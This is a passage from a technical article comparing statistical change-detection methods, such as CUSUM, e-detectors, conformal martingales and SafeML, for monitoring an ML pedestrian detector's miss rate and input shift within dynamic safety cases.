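delay ≈ ln(average run length) / KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average evidence per degraded frame, here 0.0267 nats (units of natural logarithm). For an average run length of 100,000 frames (2.8 hours), the formula gives 11.5 / 0.0267, or about 430 frames.

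That figure is asymptotic, so it is accurate only for extremely long run lengths. It corresponds to an alarm level of 11.5, which guarantees a run length of at least 100,000 frames but actually gives nearly 8 million. If engineers calibrate the level to give 100,000 frames, it drops to about 7.2, and the average delay falls to about 250 frames, or 25 seconds, even if the sum is at zero when the rise begins.

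The 500-frame sliding window with an alarm at 22 misses has a false-alarm rate similar to CUSUM's, but its expected count takes 300 frames to reach the alarm threshold. CUSUM therefore gives warning about five seconds earlier. The gain is much larger for a fault the window was not designed for. If the detector suddenly misses everyone, CUSUM raises the alarm by the seventh missed frame, whereas the 500-frame window catches a one-second blackout only 28% of the time.

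### The cost of a wrong assumption

CUSUM does not use a window length, but engineers must still choose a degraded rate. The next table compares a CUSUM built to detect a rise to 3% with one built to detect a rise to 6%. Both have an average run length of 100,000 independent frames.

| CUSUM built for | Delay if the rate rises to 3% | Delay if it rises to 6% | Delay if every frame is a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
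| 3% | about 1,950 frames | about 350 frames | 13 frames |
| 6% | about 3,800 frames | about 250 frames | 7 frames |

The CUSUM built for a rise to 6% does badly on the smaller rise to 3% because its sum increases on average only when the miss rate exceeds about 3.7%. At 3% the sum still drifts downwards, so an alarm depends on a chance cluster of misses. The version built for 3% has a smaller drawback, which is that it detects the larger rise ten seconds later. If a rise to 3% would already matter, engineers should build for 3% and accept that delay, or run both versions with higher alarm levels.

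Correlation between frames worsens the CUSUM's performance far more than a wrong degraded rate does. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring frames, even a healthy detector's misses come in runs of ten on average, and seven in a row are enough for an alarm. More than half of the runs are that long, so the CUSUM built for 6% would give a false alarm at least once every 1.5 minutes or so, instead of every 2.8 hours.

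Xie and colleagues describe a generalized CUSUM that scores each result given the results before it. In the simple model where each frame depends only on the previous one, the first miss of a run still scores 1.10, but each further miss scores only 0.004, because a miss is likely to follow another miss whether or not the detector has degraded. The method therefore in effect counts runs of misses instead of missed frames. The average evidence per degraded frame falls from 0.0267 to 0.0024, and the approximate delay for a run length of 100,000 frames rises from 430 frames to about 4,700, or nearly eight minutes. The ordinary CUSUM is faster because it counts the same evidence many times.

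### Exponentially weighted averages

An exponentially weighted average needs no assumed degraded rate. To match the chance scatter of an n-frame window, engineers set λ, the weight of the latest result, to 2/(n + 1), which is 0.004 for 500 frames. The expected average m frames after the invented detector degrades is

6% − 4% × (1 − λ)ᵐ

With an alarm level of 4.8%, the average gives roughly as few false alarms as the 500-frame window, and its expected value reaches that level after 300 frames, exactly as long as the window takes. The average reacts faster at first because it gives new frames the most weight, but this also makes it more sensitive to chance clusters, so engineers have to set a higher alarm level.

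Its practical advantage is that the computer stores one number instead of 500 results. Xie and colleagues note that the method needs no prior knowledge of the distributions before and after the change. That is true of computing the average, but setting the alarm level requires knowing how a healthy detector behaves.

### ADWIN's adjustable window

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed ADWIN (adaptive windowing) to adjust the length of its window as data arrive, so that users would not have to guess how fast conditions change. The window grows while the data look stable. After each new frame, the algorithm splits the window into an older and a newer part at every possible point and compares their averages. *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* calls this a cut check. If the averages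 differ by enough, ADWIN drops the oldest data and checks again.

In the basic version, "enough" means a difference of at least

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of frames in the two parts, n is their total, and δ is the permitted chance of a false cut. Suppose the invented detector has run for 100,000 frames at a 2% miss rate and then degrades to 6%, with δ = 0.001. The newer part needs about 6,600 frames, or 11 minutes, before a difference of four percentage points is large enough to trigger a cut. It needs this many because the formula allows for the largest possible variance, that of a coin toss, and rare misses vary much less. Another version of the test uses the measured variance and needs only about 1,000 frames, which is still four times as many as CUSUM needs.

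The false-alarm guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. If the average is constant, the chance of a false cut at each step is at most δ. With 36,000 steps an hour, a δ of 0.001 would allow up to 36 false cuts an hour on average. The real number is much lower, but we can't tell from the guarantee how much lower.

A more basic problem with using ADWIN as a safety performance indicator is that it compares the detector with its past performance, not with the 2% in the claim. ADWIN reacts to improvements as well as deterioration, and after it cuts the window, the degraded data become the new reference. Its most useful output may be the window itself, because the average over the remaining frames is an up-to-date estimate that engineers can compare with the claim.

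### Likelihood-ratio tests for an unknown shift

The generalized likelihood-ratio (GLR) test keeps the 2% as its reference but estimates the degraded rate from the data. For every possible starting point, it takes the miss rate measured since then and calculates how much better that rate explains the results than 2% does. The score for a stretch of m frames with a measured miss rate of p above 2% is

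m × [p ln(p/0.02) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.98)]

The test uses the highest score from any starting point. Twelve misses in 200 frames score 5.3, and 60 in 2,000 score 4.4, so one test covers both short, sharp rises and long, mild ones. But two consecutive misses score 7.8, and a healthy detector with independent frames produces such a pair about every four minutes. The alarm level therefore has to be higher than CUSUM's 7.2, because the test doesn't assume a known shift. Engineers can reduce this increase by setting an upper limit on the degraded rates that the test considers.

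The number of starting points grows with every frame, so practical versions consider only the last few thousand frames. This brings back the problem of choosing a window. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, point out that the best window length for a given false-alarm rate depends on the size of the shift, which is unknown. An overlong limit does less harm than an overlong fixed window because the test can still pick a recent starting point. It mainly adds computing time and requires a slightly higher alarm level.

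### Tests that remain valid at every moment

Engineers often apply an ordinary significance test repeatedly as data arrive. A test with a 10% chance of a false alarm at one planned check is much more likely to give one over hundreds of checks. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect in software that monitors automated graders of language models. A rolling significance test gave false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another, while a test designed for continuous checking gave false alarms on 3%.

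Such tests are called "anytime-valid", and a bet explains how they work. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the miss rate is at most 2%. Each miss multiplies the money by 3, and each hit multiplies it by 0.959. If the miss rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959 = 1

so the gambler expects to gain nothing, and at a lower miss rate expects to lose. An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the chance of the money ever reaching 100 units is then at most 1%, however long the game lasts. Statisticians call the gambler's money an e-process.

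Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use this kind of mathematics to test whether a deployed model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerated amount. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate from labelled test data.
2. After each new labelled result, calculate a lower confidence limit on the average error rate in service, using a formula that holds at all times simultaneously.
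3. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen δ. The errors must have a maximum size, which misses do. The observations must be independent, but their distribution may drift and their labels may arrive late. Engineers can also replace the test-data limit with a fixed threshold, such as the 2% in the claim. This would suit the invented detector better, because in one of the paper's simulations a test set of 1,000 examples added about 2.5 percentage points of uncertainty, which is more than the detector's miss rate.

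Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the procedure on images. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits, gave it blurred, shifted or scribbled-over ones, and tested for a rise of ten percentage points in its error rate. Over 50 runs, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although people would probably find this change the least disturbing. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to small photographs, and only the thickest fog consistently triggered the alarm. These results show that the test can avoid raising alarms over changes that do little harm. However, the images were separate pictures, not successive video frames.

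The test is slow to detect a late change because it averages over the whole period of service. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests an average over all the time steps so far. The gambler has a similar problem. After one healthy hour, the gambler has so little money left that it would take about 43 minutes to reach 100 units after a rise to 6%. A gambler who bets less after losses would recover sooner, but would still be slow to detect a late change.

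### E-detectors

Shin and colleagues solve this problem by letting a new gambler start at every frame with one new unit. The total money of all the gamblers is an example of what they call an e-detector, and one line updates it:

new total = multiplier × (old total + 1)

If engineers raise an alarm when the total reaches 100,000, the average run length to false alarm is at least 100,000 frames, so they can set the level without simulation. This guaranteed minimum is fairly close to the actual average, which is about 145,000 frames for the invented detector. For a CUSUM whose level is set using the same guarantee, the actual average is nearly 8 million frames.

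The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so engineers can combine versions built for different shifts. With four equally weighted versions, the one built for the actual shift has to reach four times the alarm threshold to trigger the alarm by itself. In the running example, this delays the alarm by at most about 50 frames.

In the paper's simulation, the rate of an event rose from 50% to 60%, and the target run length was 500 observations. The e-detector was given only a range for the new rate, 51% to 99%, but it often had a shorter average delay than a CUSUM that was given the exact new rate. This does not contradict Moustakides, whose proof concerns the worst case. Shin and colleagues also applied the method to the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results and detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

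A detector can have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. For example, a detector that raises an alarm at once half the time, and otherwise runs for 200,000 frames, has an average run length of 100,000 frames. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) proves that e-detectors cannot behave like this, because their chance of a false alarm within the first t frames is at most t divided by the alarm level. With a level of 100,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first ten minutes is at most 6%. The paper also shows that the bound can use exposure instead of clock time, so that only frames with a pedestrian in view count towards t.

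Shin and colleagues allow dependent results but assume that, before the change, the chance of a miss never exceeds the healthy limit, whatever the earlier results were. Video frames violate this assumption. In the running example with a correlation of 0.9, the chance of a miss right after another miss is about 90%, not 2%. The gamblers would repeatedly triple their money during a single run of misses, so a healthy detector would trigger the alarm. Betting on one result per pedestrian comes much closer to meeting the assumption.

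*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that e-detectors failed badly on replayed real forecasting data, raising an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends that anyone who claims an anytime-valid guarantee also report how often the installed software raises an alarm on clean data, and check how strongly the observations depend on one another.

*What Changed?* (2026) got better results with a betting test on artificial data. The test raised no false alarms and took about 20% longer to detect changes, but the paper used only ten random runs of each type of stream. It also notes that the guarantee covers one period of monitoring. The test restarts after each alarm, so to limit false alarms over a vehicle's lifetime, engineers have to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among all the restarts.

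### Conformal test martingales

Conformal test martingales are bets against a broader claim, that nothing about the data has changed. The method first scores how unusual each observation is, for example by how far a prediction was from the correct answer. It then calculates the share of earlier observations that scored at least as high. This share is called a p-value, and a p-value of 0.05 means the new observation is among the most unusual 5%. As long as nothing changes, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

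The gambler bets that small p-values will become more common. In the version that Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use, a bet on small values multiplies the money by

1 − (p − 0.5)

so a p-value of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. Thirteen values of 0.05 in a row would turn one unit into more than 100. The chance of ever reaching c times the starting money is at most 1/c if the observations are exchangeable, which means that every order of the same observations is equally likely. Driving data are not exchangeable, because dusk always comes between day and night, so this martingale may raise an alarm every evening. It can also run on the inputs alone, without labels, as a test for unfamiliar images.

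*WATCH* addresses harmless changes by giving old observations more weight when they resemble the new ones. Prinster and colleagues tested this on small photographs with altered brightness. When they slightly altered fewer than half of the images, the standard martingale raised an unnecessary alarm but the weighted martingale did not. When they severely altered 70% of the images, the weighted martingale raised an alarm too.

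*WATCH* also compares delays on three tabular datasets. With the chance of ever giving a false alarm limited to 1%, the weighted martingale needed 116, 190 and 173 observations on average, against 537, 603 and 803 for a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. However, the martingale looks for any unexplained change, while the other test looks for a higher error rate. The gap shrank when both methods limited false alarms by average run length instead. The weighted martingale then needed 102, 156 and 143 observations, against 111, 154 and 193 for a version of the other test that checks after every observation. *WATCH* describes its method as significantly faster, which fits these later results on the third dataset but not the second.

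The choice of score matters as much as the mathematics. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a score that does not match the eventual change may have almost no power to detect it. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, monitors whether a model's stated probabilities are accurate, and reports detection rates close to those of the best alternatives but a much longer delay when only part of the data drifts. Work on video is just beginning, with *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) applying e-processes to decide frame by frame whether tracking software has lost its object.

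### What an assessor can check

| Method | What engineers must choose or know | What it guarantees | How an assessor can audit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Healthy rate, window length, alarm count | A calculated false-alarm rate, if frames are independent | Easily, by recounting the misses |
| CUSUM | Healthy and degraded rates, alarm level | Shortest worst-case delay for that shift, if frames are independent | Easily, by repeating one addition per frame |
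| Exponentially weighted average | Healthy rate, λ, alarm level | Nothing without further calculation or simulation | Easily for the average, less so for the alarm level |
| ADWIN | Permitted chance of a false cut | A limit on false cuts at each step, if frames are independent | With difficulty, by rebuilding every window |
| Window-limited GLR test | Healthy rate, longest window, alarm level | Near-optimal delay only in the limit of rare false alarms | By rerunning the software and its calibration |
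| Anytime-valid risk test | Tolerated error rate, δ, labels | A limit on the chance of ever giving a false alarm, if results are independent | By checking one formula and the labels |
| E-detector | Highest healthy chance of a miss after any history, range of shifts | A minimum average run length and a limit on early false alarms | By checking that the average multiplier is at most 1 |
| Conformal test martingale | Unusualness score, reference data, betting rule | A limit on the chance of ever giving a false alarm, if data are exchangeable | With difficulty, because the p-values depend on stored data and random tie-breaking |

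In an audit, the arithmetic is usually easier to check than the assumptions. An assessor can confirm in a minute that the e-detector's average multiplier is 1, but confirming that the chance of a miss never exceeds 2%, whatever the history, requires recordings from healthy vehicles. Published theory also needs checking. The first four versions of *WATCH* left out a condition that its main theorem needs. Prinster and colleagues later corrected the error and gave a three-observation counterexample to the original theorem. They say the error did not affect their experiments.

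Assessors also have little precedent to guide them. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on automated risk decisions, says that nobody has yet applied anytime-valid methods to assessing evidence for governance. A team could keep the plain windowed miss rate as the indicator in the safety case and run a CUSUM or an e-detector beside it as an earlier alarm. It could then replay the same healthy recordings through both and give the assessor the number of false alarms from each.

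## Can a shift in the inputs stand in for a count of errors?

CUSUM, e-detectors and the plain miss rate all require each frame to be scored as a hit or a miss. Other indicators need no scores and compare recent images, or the features that a neural network calculates from them, with the network's training data. A large difference means there is a distribution shift, so the system's test results may no longer apply, but the detector does not necessarily miss more people.

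### SafeML, step by step

Koorosh Aslansefat and colleagues introduced SafeML in 2020. It treats the model as a black box and works in four steps:

1. Before release, engineers store the empirical distribution of each feature for each class in their labelled data. For any value x, this distribution gives the share of examples at or below x.
2. In service, the software collects inputs in a buffer and sorts them by the class that the model assigns to them.
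3. It calculates the distance between the buffered and stored distributions, and resamples the data at random to estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.
4. If the distance is below a threshold, the system accepts the model's outputs. If it is slightly above, the system gathers more data. If it is far above, the system hands over, for example to a human operator.

Two common distances illustrate step 3. Suppose the feature is an image's average brightness. Four training images have values of 40, 50, 60 and 70, and four recent ones have 50, 60, 70 and 80. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance compares the share of images at or below each brightness in the two sets and takes the largest difference. At a brightness of 45, the share is 25% for the training images and 0% for the recent ones. No other brightness gives a larger difference, so the distance is 0.25. The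 Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount by which the values must move to turn one set into the other. Moving each training value up by 10 gives the recent set, so the distance is 10.

If the recent values were 40, 50, 60 and 170, perhaps because of glare in one image, the Wasserstein distance would rise to 25. The KS distance would still be 0.25, because it doesn't reflect how far the odd image lies from the rest.

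### Choosing the buffer and the threshold

With the original method, engineers had to guess the buffer size and the threshold. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to choose both.

For the buffer, they used power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to have a given chance of detecting a difference of a given size. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two means divided by the standard deviation. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the textbook formula for two equal groups is

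n ≈ 15.7 / d²

A shift of 0.4 standard deviations needs about 98 samples in each group, and a shift of 0.2 needs about 390. The largest result in the study by Farhad and colleagues was 91 samples, which they multiplied by a safety factor of 1.3 before choosing a buffer of 120 frames, or four seconds at 30 frames a second. They based the effect size, d, on the difference between their training and test data, so the buffer is sized to detect that difference, which may be larger or smaller than the one that harms the model.

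For the threshold, they measured how far the model's misclassified test samples lay from the training data. They tried this with three classifiers.

| Classifier | KS distance, correct | KS distance, misclassified | Wasserstein distance, correct | Wasserstein distance, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.019 | 0.083 | 0.000032 | 0.000143 |
| Random forest | 0.034 | 0.107 | 0.000124 | 0.000437 |
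| Recurrent neural network | 0.058 | 0.177 | 0.000044 | 0.000213 |

The misclassified samples were three to five times as far from the training data as the correctly classified ones. There were fewer misclassified samples, and smaller sets tend to give larger distances by chance, so the team repeated the comparison with varying numbers of samples. The misclassified samples were always farther away, and their distance grew with the number of samples. Part of this growth may come from how the distance is calculated. Two other distances in the study, Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling, are usually multiplied by the sample size, so they grow even when the underlying difference does not. A threshold set for one buffer size may therefore be wrong for another.

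The distances in the table come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The classifiers judged whether a simulated driver was safe, moderate or dangerous; they did not recognise objects in images. In the test of the complete method, Farhad and colleagues counted a buffer as correct if the model classified at least 96 of its 120 samples correctly, and as incorrect only if it got all 120 wrong. By this standard, detectors with miss rates of 2% and 6% would both count as correct. Even with these extremes, the method worked much worse for the dangerous driver than for the moderate one.

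Another test of SafeML used photographs of German traffic signs and features from the last layer of a neural network. The network was 99.73% accurate, which left too few errors to study, so the researchers excluded one type of sign and accuracy fell to 97.5%. SafeML then separated correct from incorrect classifications completely. But most of the errors were on the excluded sign, so the result mainly shows that the method can detect an unfamiliar type of sign and gives little evidence about errors on familiar ones. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which adapts the method to quantum machine learning, still lists the choice of threshold as a challenge.

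### From a flag to a probability

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects SafeML to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables that influence one another according to stated probabilities. In the paper's simulation, automated vehicles follow a human-driven leader and read speed-limit signs. SafeML compares each sign's red, green and blue pixel values with those of training images of the predicted class. It flags the reading as unreliable if the difference in any colour is significant at the 1% level. The Bayesian network combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the leader and the quality of its sensors to give a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

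For a vehicle below the speed limit and at a safe distance, the network without SafeML assigned a 42% probability to "fully safe" and 4% to "critical ML failure". With a SafeML flag, these became 2% and 54%, and the system switched to a simpler form of cruise control. Engineers can therefore weigh the flag with other evidence instead of acting on it alone, although in this case it outweighed everything else.

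The 54% does not measure the chance that the reading is wrong. The network gave the same figure for five misread signs and for one that the classifier had read correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues accept such false alarms because the fallback is safe. One likely cause is that they compared single images with a whole class. A photograph taken in shade has a narrower range of pixel values than thousands of pooled photographs, so an ordinary image can differ significantly from its own class.

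### A martingale over the latest frames

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) built a detector that works on a sliding window of video, described in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. They simulated a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h. A neural network estimated the distance to the vehicle from camera images 20 times a second, and a controller used the estimate to brake. They trained the network in dry weather and light rain. In 92 of 200 test runs, they made the rain heavier than any in training. In one of these runs, the error in the estimated distance grew to almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

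A second network scored how unusual each image was. The detector converted the score to a p-value by comparing it with the scores of 2,040 reference images, and combined the p-values in a conformal test martingale, the bet against "nothing has changed". For each ε between 0 and 1, it multiplied together the factors

ε × p^(ε − 1)

for all frames in the window, then averaged the products over ε. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 contributes a factor of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 a factor of 0.71.

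Consecutive frames are so similar that a product over the whole drive would keep growing even in familiar weather. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore used only the last 5, 10 or 20 frames. This shorter window stops the growth but loses the martingale's guarantee on false alarms, so they chose the thresholds by searching for settings with a short delay.

| Window | Alarm threshold (logarithm) | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Average delay |
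|---|---|---|---|
| 5 frames | 8 | 2 | 15.1 frames (0.76 s) |
| 5 frames | 9 | 1 | 20.9 frames (1.04 s) |
| 10 frames | 12 | 1 | 14.4 frames (0.72 s) |
| 10 frames | 14 | 0 | 17.8 frames (0.89 s) |
| 20 frames | 16 | 1 | 12.0 frames (0.60 s) |
| 20 frames | 17 | 0 | 13.3 frames (0.66 s) |

Every version detected all 92 shifts. The longest window detected them fastest, much as the 500-frame window outperformed the 100-frame one for the invented detector. But each run lasts about seven seconds, so the 108 normal runs total about 13 minutes of driving, far too little to show how many false alarms the detector would give in an hour. The delay is measured from when the rain exceeds the training range, which may not be when the distance estimates become dangerous.

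A second version generated several variants of the current image instead of using earlier frames, and accumulated the evidence with CUSUM. Its average delays were 17.6 to 19.8 frames, with at most two false alarms. With 20 variants, it took 75 milliseconds per image, longer than the 50 milliseconds between images, although the paper describes both versions as fast enough for real time.

*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) deals with obvious but harmless changes in video. It compares camera frames with a stored clean reference to detect tampering, such as a covered lens. Rapid changes in brightness caused false alarms in 77% of tests when the detector did not allow for them, and in 22% when it did. The detector also began to raise false alarms when day changed to night. Updating the reference with every frame would adapt it to nightfall,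 but in the test this also adapted it to a covered lens, and the alarm disappeared.

Other recent monitors predict outcomes instead of measuring how unusual the input is. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) predicts whether a robot will fail at its task and raises an alarm when the predicted risk exceeds a limit. It sets the limit using successful runs and varies it over the course of the task, because the risk score changes naturally as the task progresses. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) uses a window of camera images to predict whether the system will satisfy a formal safety rule. Both need training data on the outcomes they predict, unlike a plain distance measure.

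### Shift without harm, and harm without shift

The emergency-braking detector treated a roadside speed-limit sign as unusual, although the sign had no bearing on braking. In another experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos tested the detector on a simulated car whose neural network steered directly from camera images. They painted black lines on the road to disrupt its steering in 105 runs. The detector raised an alarm in all of them, but the car crashed in only 69. The input had changed just as visibly in the other 36.

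Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) provide evidence both for and against using input shifts in place of an error count in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They trained a network to find runways in images of landings, and a monitor to flag any image with unusual brightness, saturation, detail or number of edges. They then altered 2,212 test images in various ways. An image counts as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it badly or reported one that wasn't there. The last three columns below were calculated from the published results.

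| Test images | Images with an error | Images flagged | Error rate among flagged images | Error rate among unflagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% | 30% | 23% |
| Moderate frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 31% | 41% |

In heavy fog, the share of flagged images rose fivefold while errors rose by less than half. With frosted blur, errors nearly doubled, but the monitor flagged no more images, and those it flagged were less likely to contain an error than the others. An indicator that counted flags over a window would raise an alarm for fog but not for blur, which increased errors more.

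A second monitor, which learned the usual range of the network's internal features for correct detections, did not solve the problem. It did better on unaltered images, where 38% of the images it flagged contained an error, compared with 18% of the rest. But when heavy noise raised the share of images with an error from 20% to 82%, the share it flagged rose only from 11% to 13%. A likely reason is that it checks features only where the network reports a runway, so it has nothing to check when the network misses the runway completely.

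The same shift can also harm one model more than another. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained several networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on another. The accuracy of a small network fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, and that of a network with a different design from 98.8% to 91.5%. A distance between the two sets of photographs would be the same for both networks. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from inputs outside the "model scope", the set of inputs that a particular model gets right.

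Errors can rise even when the inputs don't change, as in the earlier example of lamp posts and people in dark coats. Prinster and colleagues imagine the same problem in a tool that predicts the risk of sepsis from a patient's age. If a new microbe makes the illness more severe in children, the tool's predictions for them become wrong, but no test of the ages alone could detect this. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states that it is "in general" impossible to judge a loss of performance without labels.

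### Wrong groups, many features and similar frames

SafeML groups recent inputs by predicted class because the true class is unknown. If a classifier misreads a 30 km/h sign as 80, SafeML compares the image with training images of 80 km/h signs. The image may differ noticeably from them, which helps reveal the error. But if SafeML uses the same features as the classifier, it may also fail to distinguish the image from an 80 km/h sign.

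A missed pedestrian belongs to no group. Suppose 5% of the pedestrians in the training data are in dim light, and the share in service rises to 20%. If the hypothetical detector finds every pedestrian, the KS distance for a simple bright-or-dim feature is 0.15. If it misses everyone in dim light, the pedestrians it reports are all in bright light, and the distance falls to 0.05. The detector then misses 20% of pedestrians, yet the recent data look closer to the training data than they would with a perfect detector.

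Comparing each feature separately within each class causes further problems. A network with 512 features and 43 classes of sign requires 22,016 comparisons, of which about 220 would be significant by chance at the 1% level. A buffer of 120 images also provides fewer than three per class on average. Separate comparisons can also miss new combinations of features. If half the training images show dry days and the other half wet nights, an equal mix of wet days and dry nights leaves the distributions of light and wetness unchanged, even though every image shows an unfamiliar combination. Distances computed over all features together can detect this, but they generally need many more samples.

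Almansour and Tonguz tried windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs and found that detection generally improved with window size, although one test did well with only 16. Methods that judged single images did much worse, with false-positive rates of 83% to 88% at settings that gave a 95% detection rate. But the results for windows count only how many shifted windows the tests detected, so they don't measure false alarms. The photographs were also separate scenes, not successive video frames.

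Video from a normal drive can look unlike the training set. Suppose the invented detector's training images come from hundreds of streets, and the vehicle spends four seconds on a shady one. All 120 frames may fall in the darkest quarter of the training images, which gives a KS distance of at least 0.75. With 120 independent frames and a large training set, any distance above about 0.12 would be significant at the 5% level. The test correctly shows that these four seconds are not a random sample of the training data, but the same is true of any four seconds of driving.

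The obvious remedy is to compare each window with windows from healthy drives instead of with shuffled images, but this can make faults much harder to detect. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports tests on two real data streams. Thresholds that gave false alarms in 5% of runs on shuffled data gave them in 68% to 99% of runs when the data kept their original order. Setting the thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms but left the detectors with almost no power to detect the target fault.

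### The case for watching the inputs

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, treat a whole episode, such as one aircraft's taxi to the runway, as a single observation, which avoids much of the correlation between frames. They train a network to predict which of two episodes is more recent. If nothing has changed, it is right about half the time. Each correct answer multiplies a running score by 1.46, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. Raising an alarm when the score reaches 100 limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm to 1% if the episodes are exchangeable. Twelve correct answers in a row would not trigger the alarm, so the method suits gradual changes and cannot protect the current trip.

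Luo and colleagues tested their method on an aircraft taxiing in a flight simulator and on a small free-floating robot in a laboratory. It warned before a failure in every experiment and detected gradual changes up to 11 times as fast as an earlier method. They argue that a count of errors may rise only after performance has fallen. Other parts of the system can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it. For the invented detector, haze might slowly reduce the contrast of every image while the miss rate stays at 2%, until the detector starts missing people in dark clothes.

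Testing for a shift in the inputs gives early warning without labels, but it also raises alarms for harmless changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises shift tests for this and instead tracks disagreement between models, much as other monitors compare sensors.

A distance from the training data is therefore a poor substitute for the miss rate, but it can be an SPI for a different claim. The safety case assumes that conditions in service resemble those in which engineers measured the 2% miss rate. Engineers can check that assumption directly by measuring the distance from the test data, with a limit taken from healthy drives. If the distance crosses that limit while the measured miss rate stays at 2%, they have reason to label frames from the new conditions before relying on the old test results there.

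## How does the figure change confidence in the safety case?

Suppose the hypothetical detector misses the pedestrian in 36 of 600 frames, or 6%, which is three times the 2% in the claim. Engineers then have to decide how this affects their confidence in the claim and in the broader claims it supports. They can treat the claim as refuted, lower the probability that it is true, or revise an opinion that also records how much they don't know.

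Traditionally, a safety case hardly changed after release. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises this view as holding that if experience in service forces engineers to change the argument, it was invalid from the start. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Ibrahim Habli) proposed dynamic safety cases, which engineers revise throughout a system's life as data arrive. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney calls the safety case an "active document" that should govern what an organisation does. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) reports that practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce.

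### Treating the claim as refuted

The simplest rule is that a violation defeats the claim. Ratiu and colleagues follow this rule and call each violation a latent defect in the safety case. They don't conclude that the whole system is unsafe, because other safety mechanisms and margins often stop a failure low in the argument from causing a loss.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, use the same idea to decide what to monitor. Before release, they ask what could defeat each element of the safety case in service. They write each answer as a "challenge claim" and list the evidence that would show it to be true. For each piece of evidence, they then define what to monitor, how to judge it, and what value triggers a response. Their example is an autonomous vehicle's object detector.

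| Challenge to the safety case | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector performs worse in service than required | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the rate in testing by 10% |
| Operating conditions differ from those predicted | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images fall outside the range of the test data |
| The vehicle has changed since testing | Sensors, processors and other hardware | Any report of a modification |
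| The detection software has changed | Version number | A version that nobody has approved is running |

This method connects every monitor to a claim, and it reveals needs that a team might miss if it monitored only what was easy to measure. Only one of these four monitors is an error rate. But the method does not ensure that a trigger is statistically sound. If a healthy fleet averages 100 misses per 1,000 miles, and the misses are independent, it will exceed the 10% trigger by chance in about 15% of 1,000-mile blocks. To reduce this to 0.1%, each block would have to be long enough to average about 950 misses.

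The 10% trigger also does not test the safety requirement itself. In the example, the detector did much better in testing than required, so it would still meet the requirement if it were 10% worse. The assumption that the test results describe performance in service has failed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes these two situations as "rebutting" defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, and "undercutting" defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A measured miss rate clearly above 2% rebuts the claim about the example detector. An unapproved software version only undercuts it, because the new version might be better.

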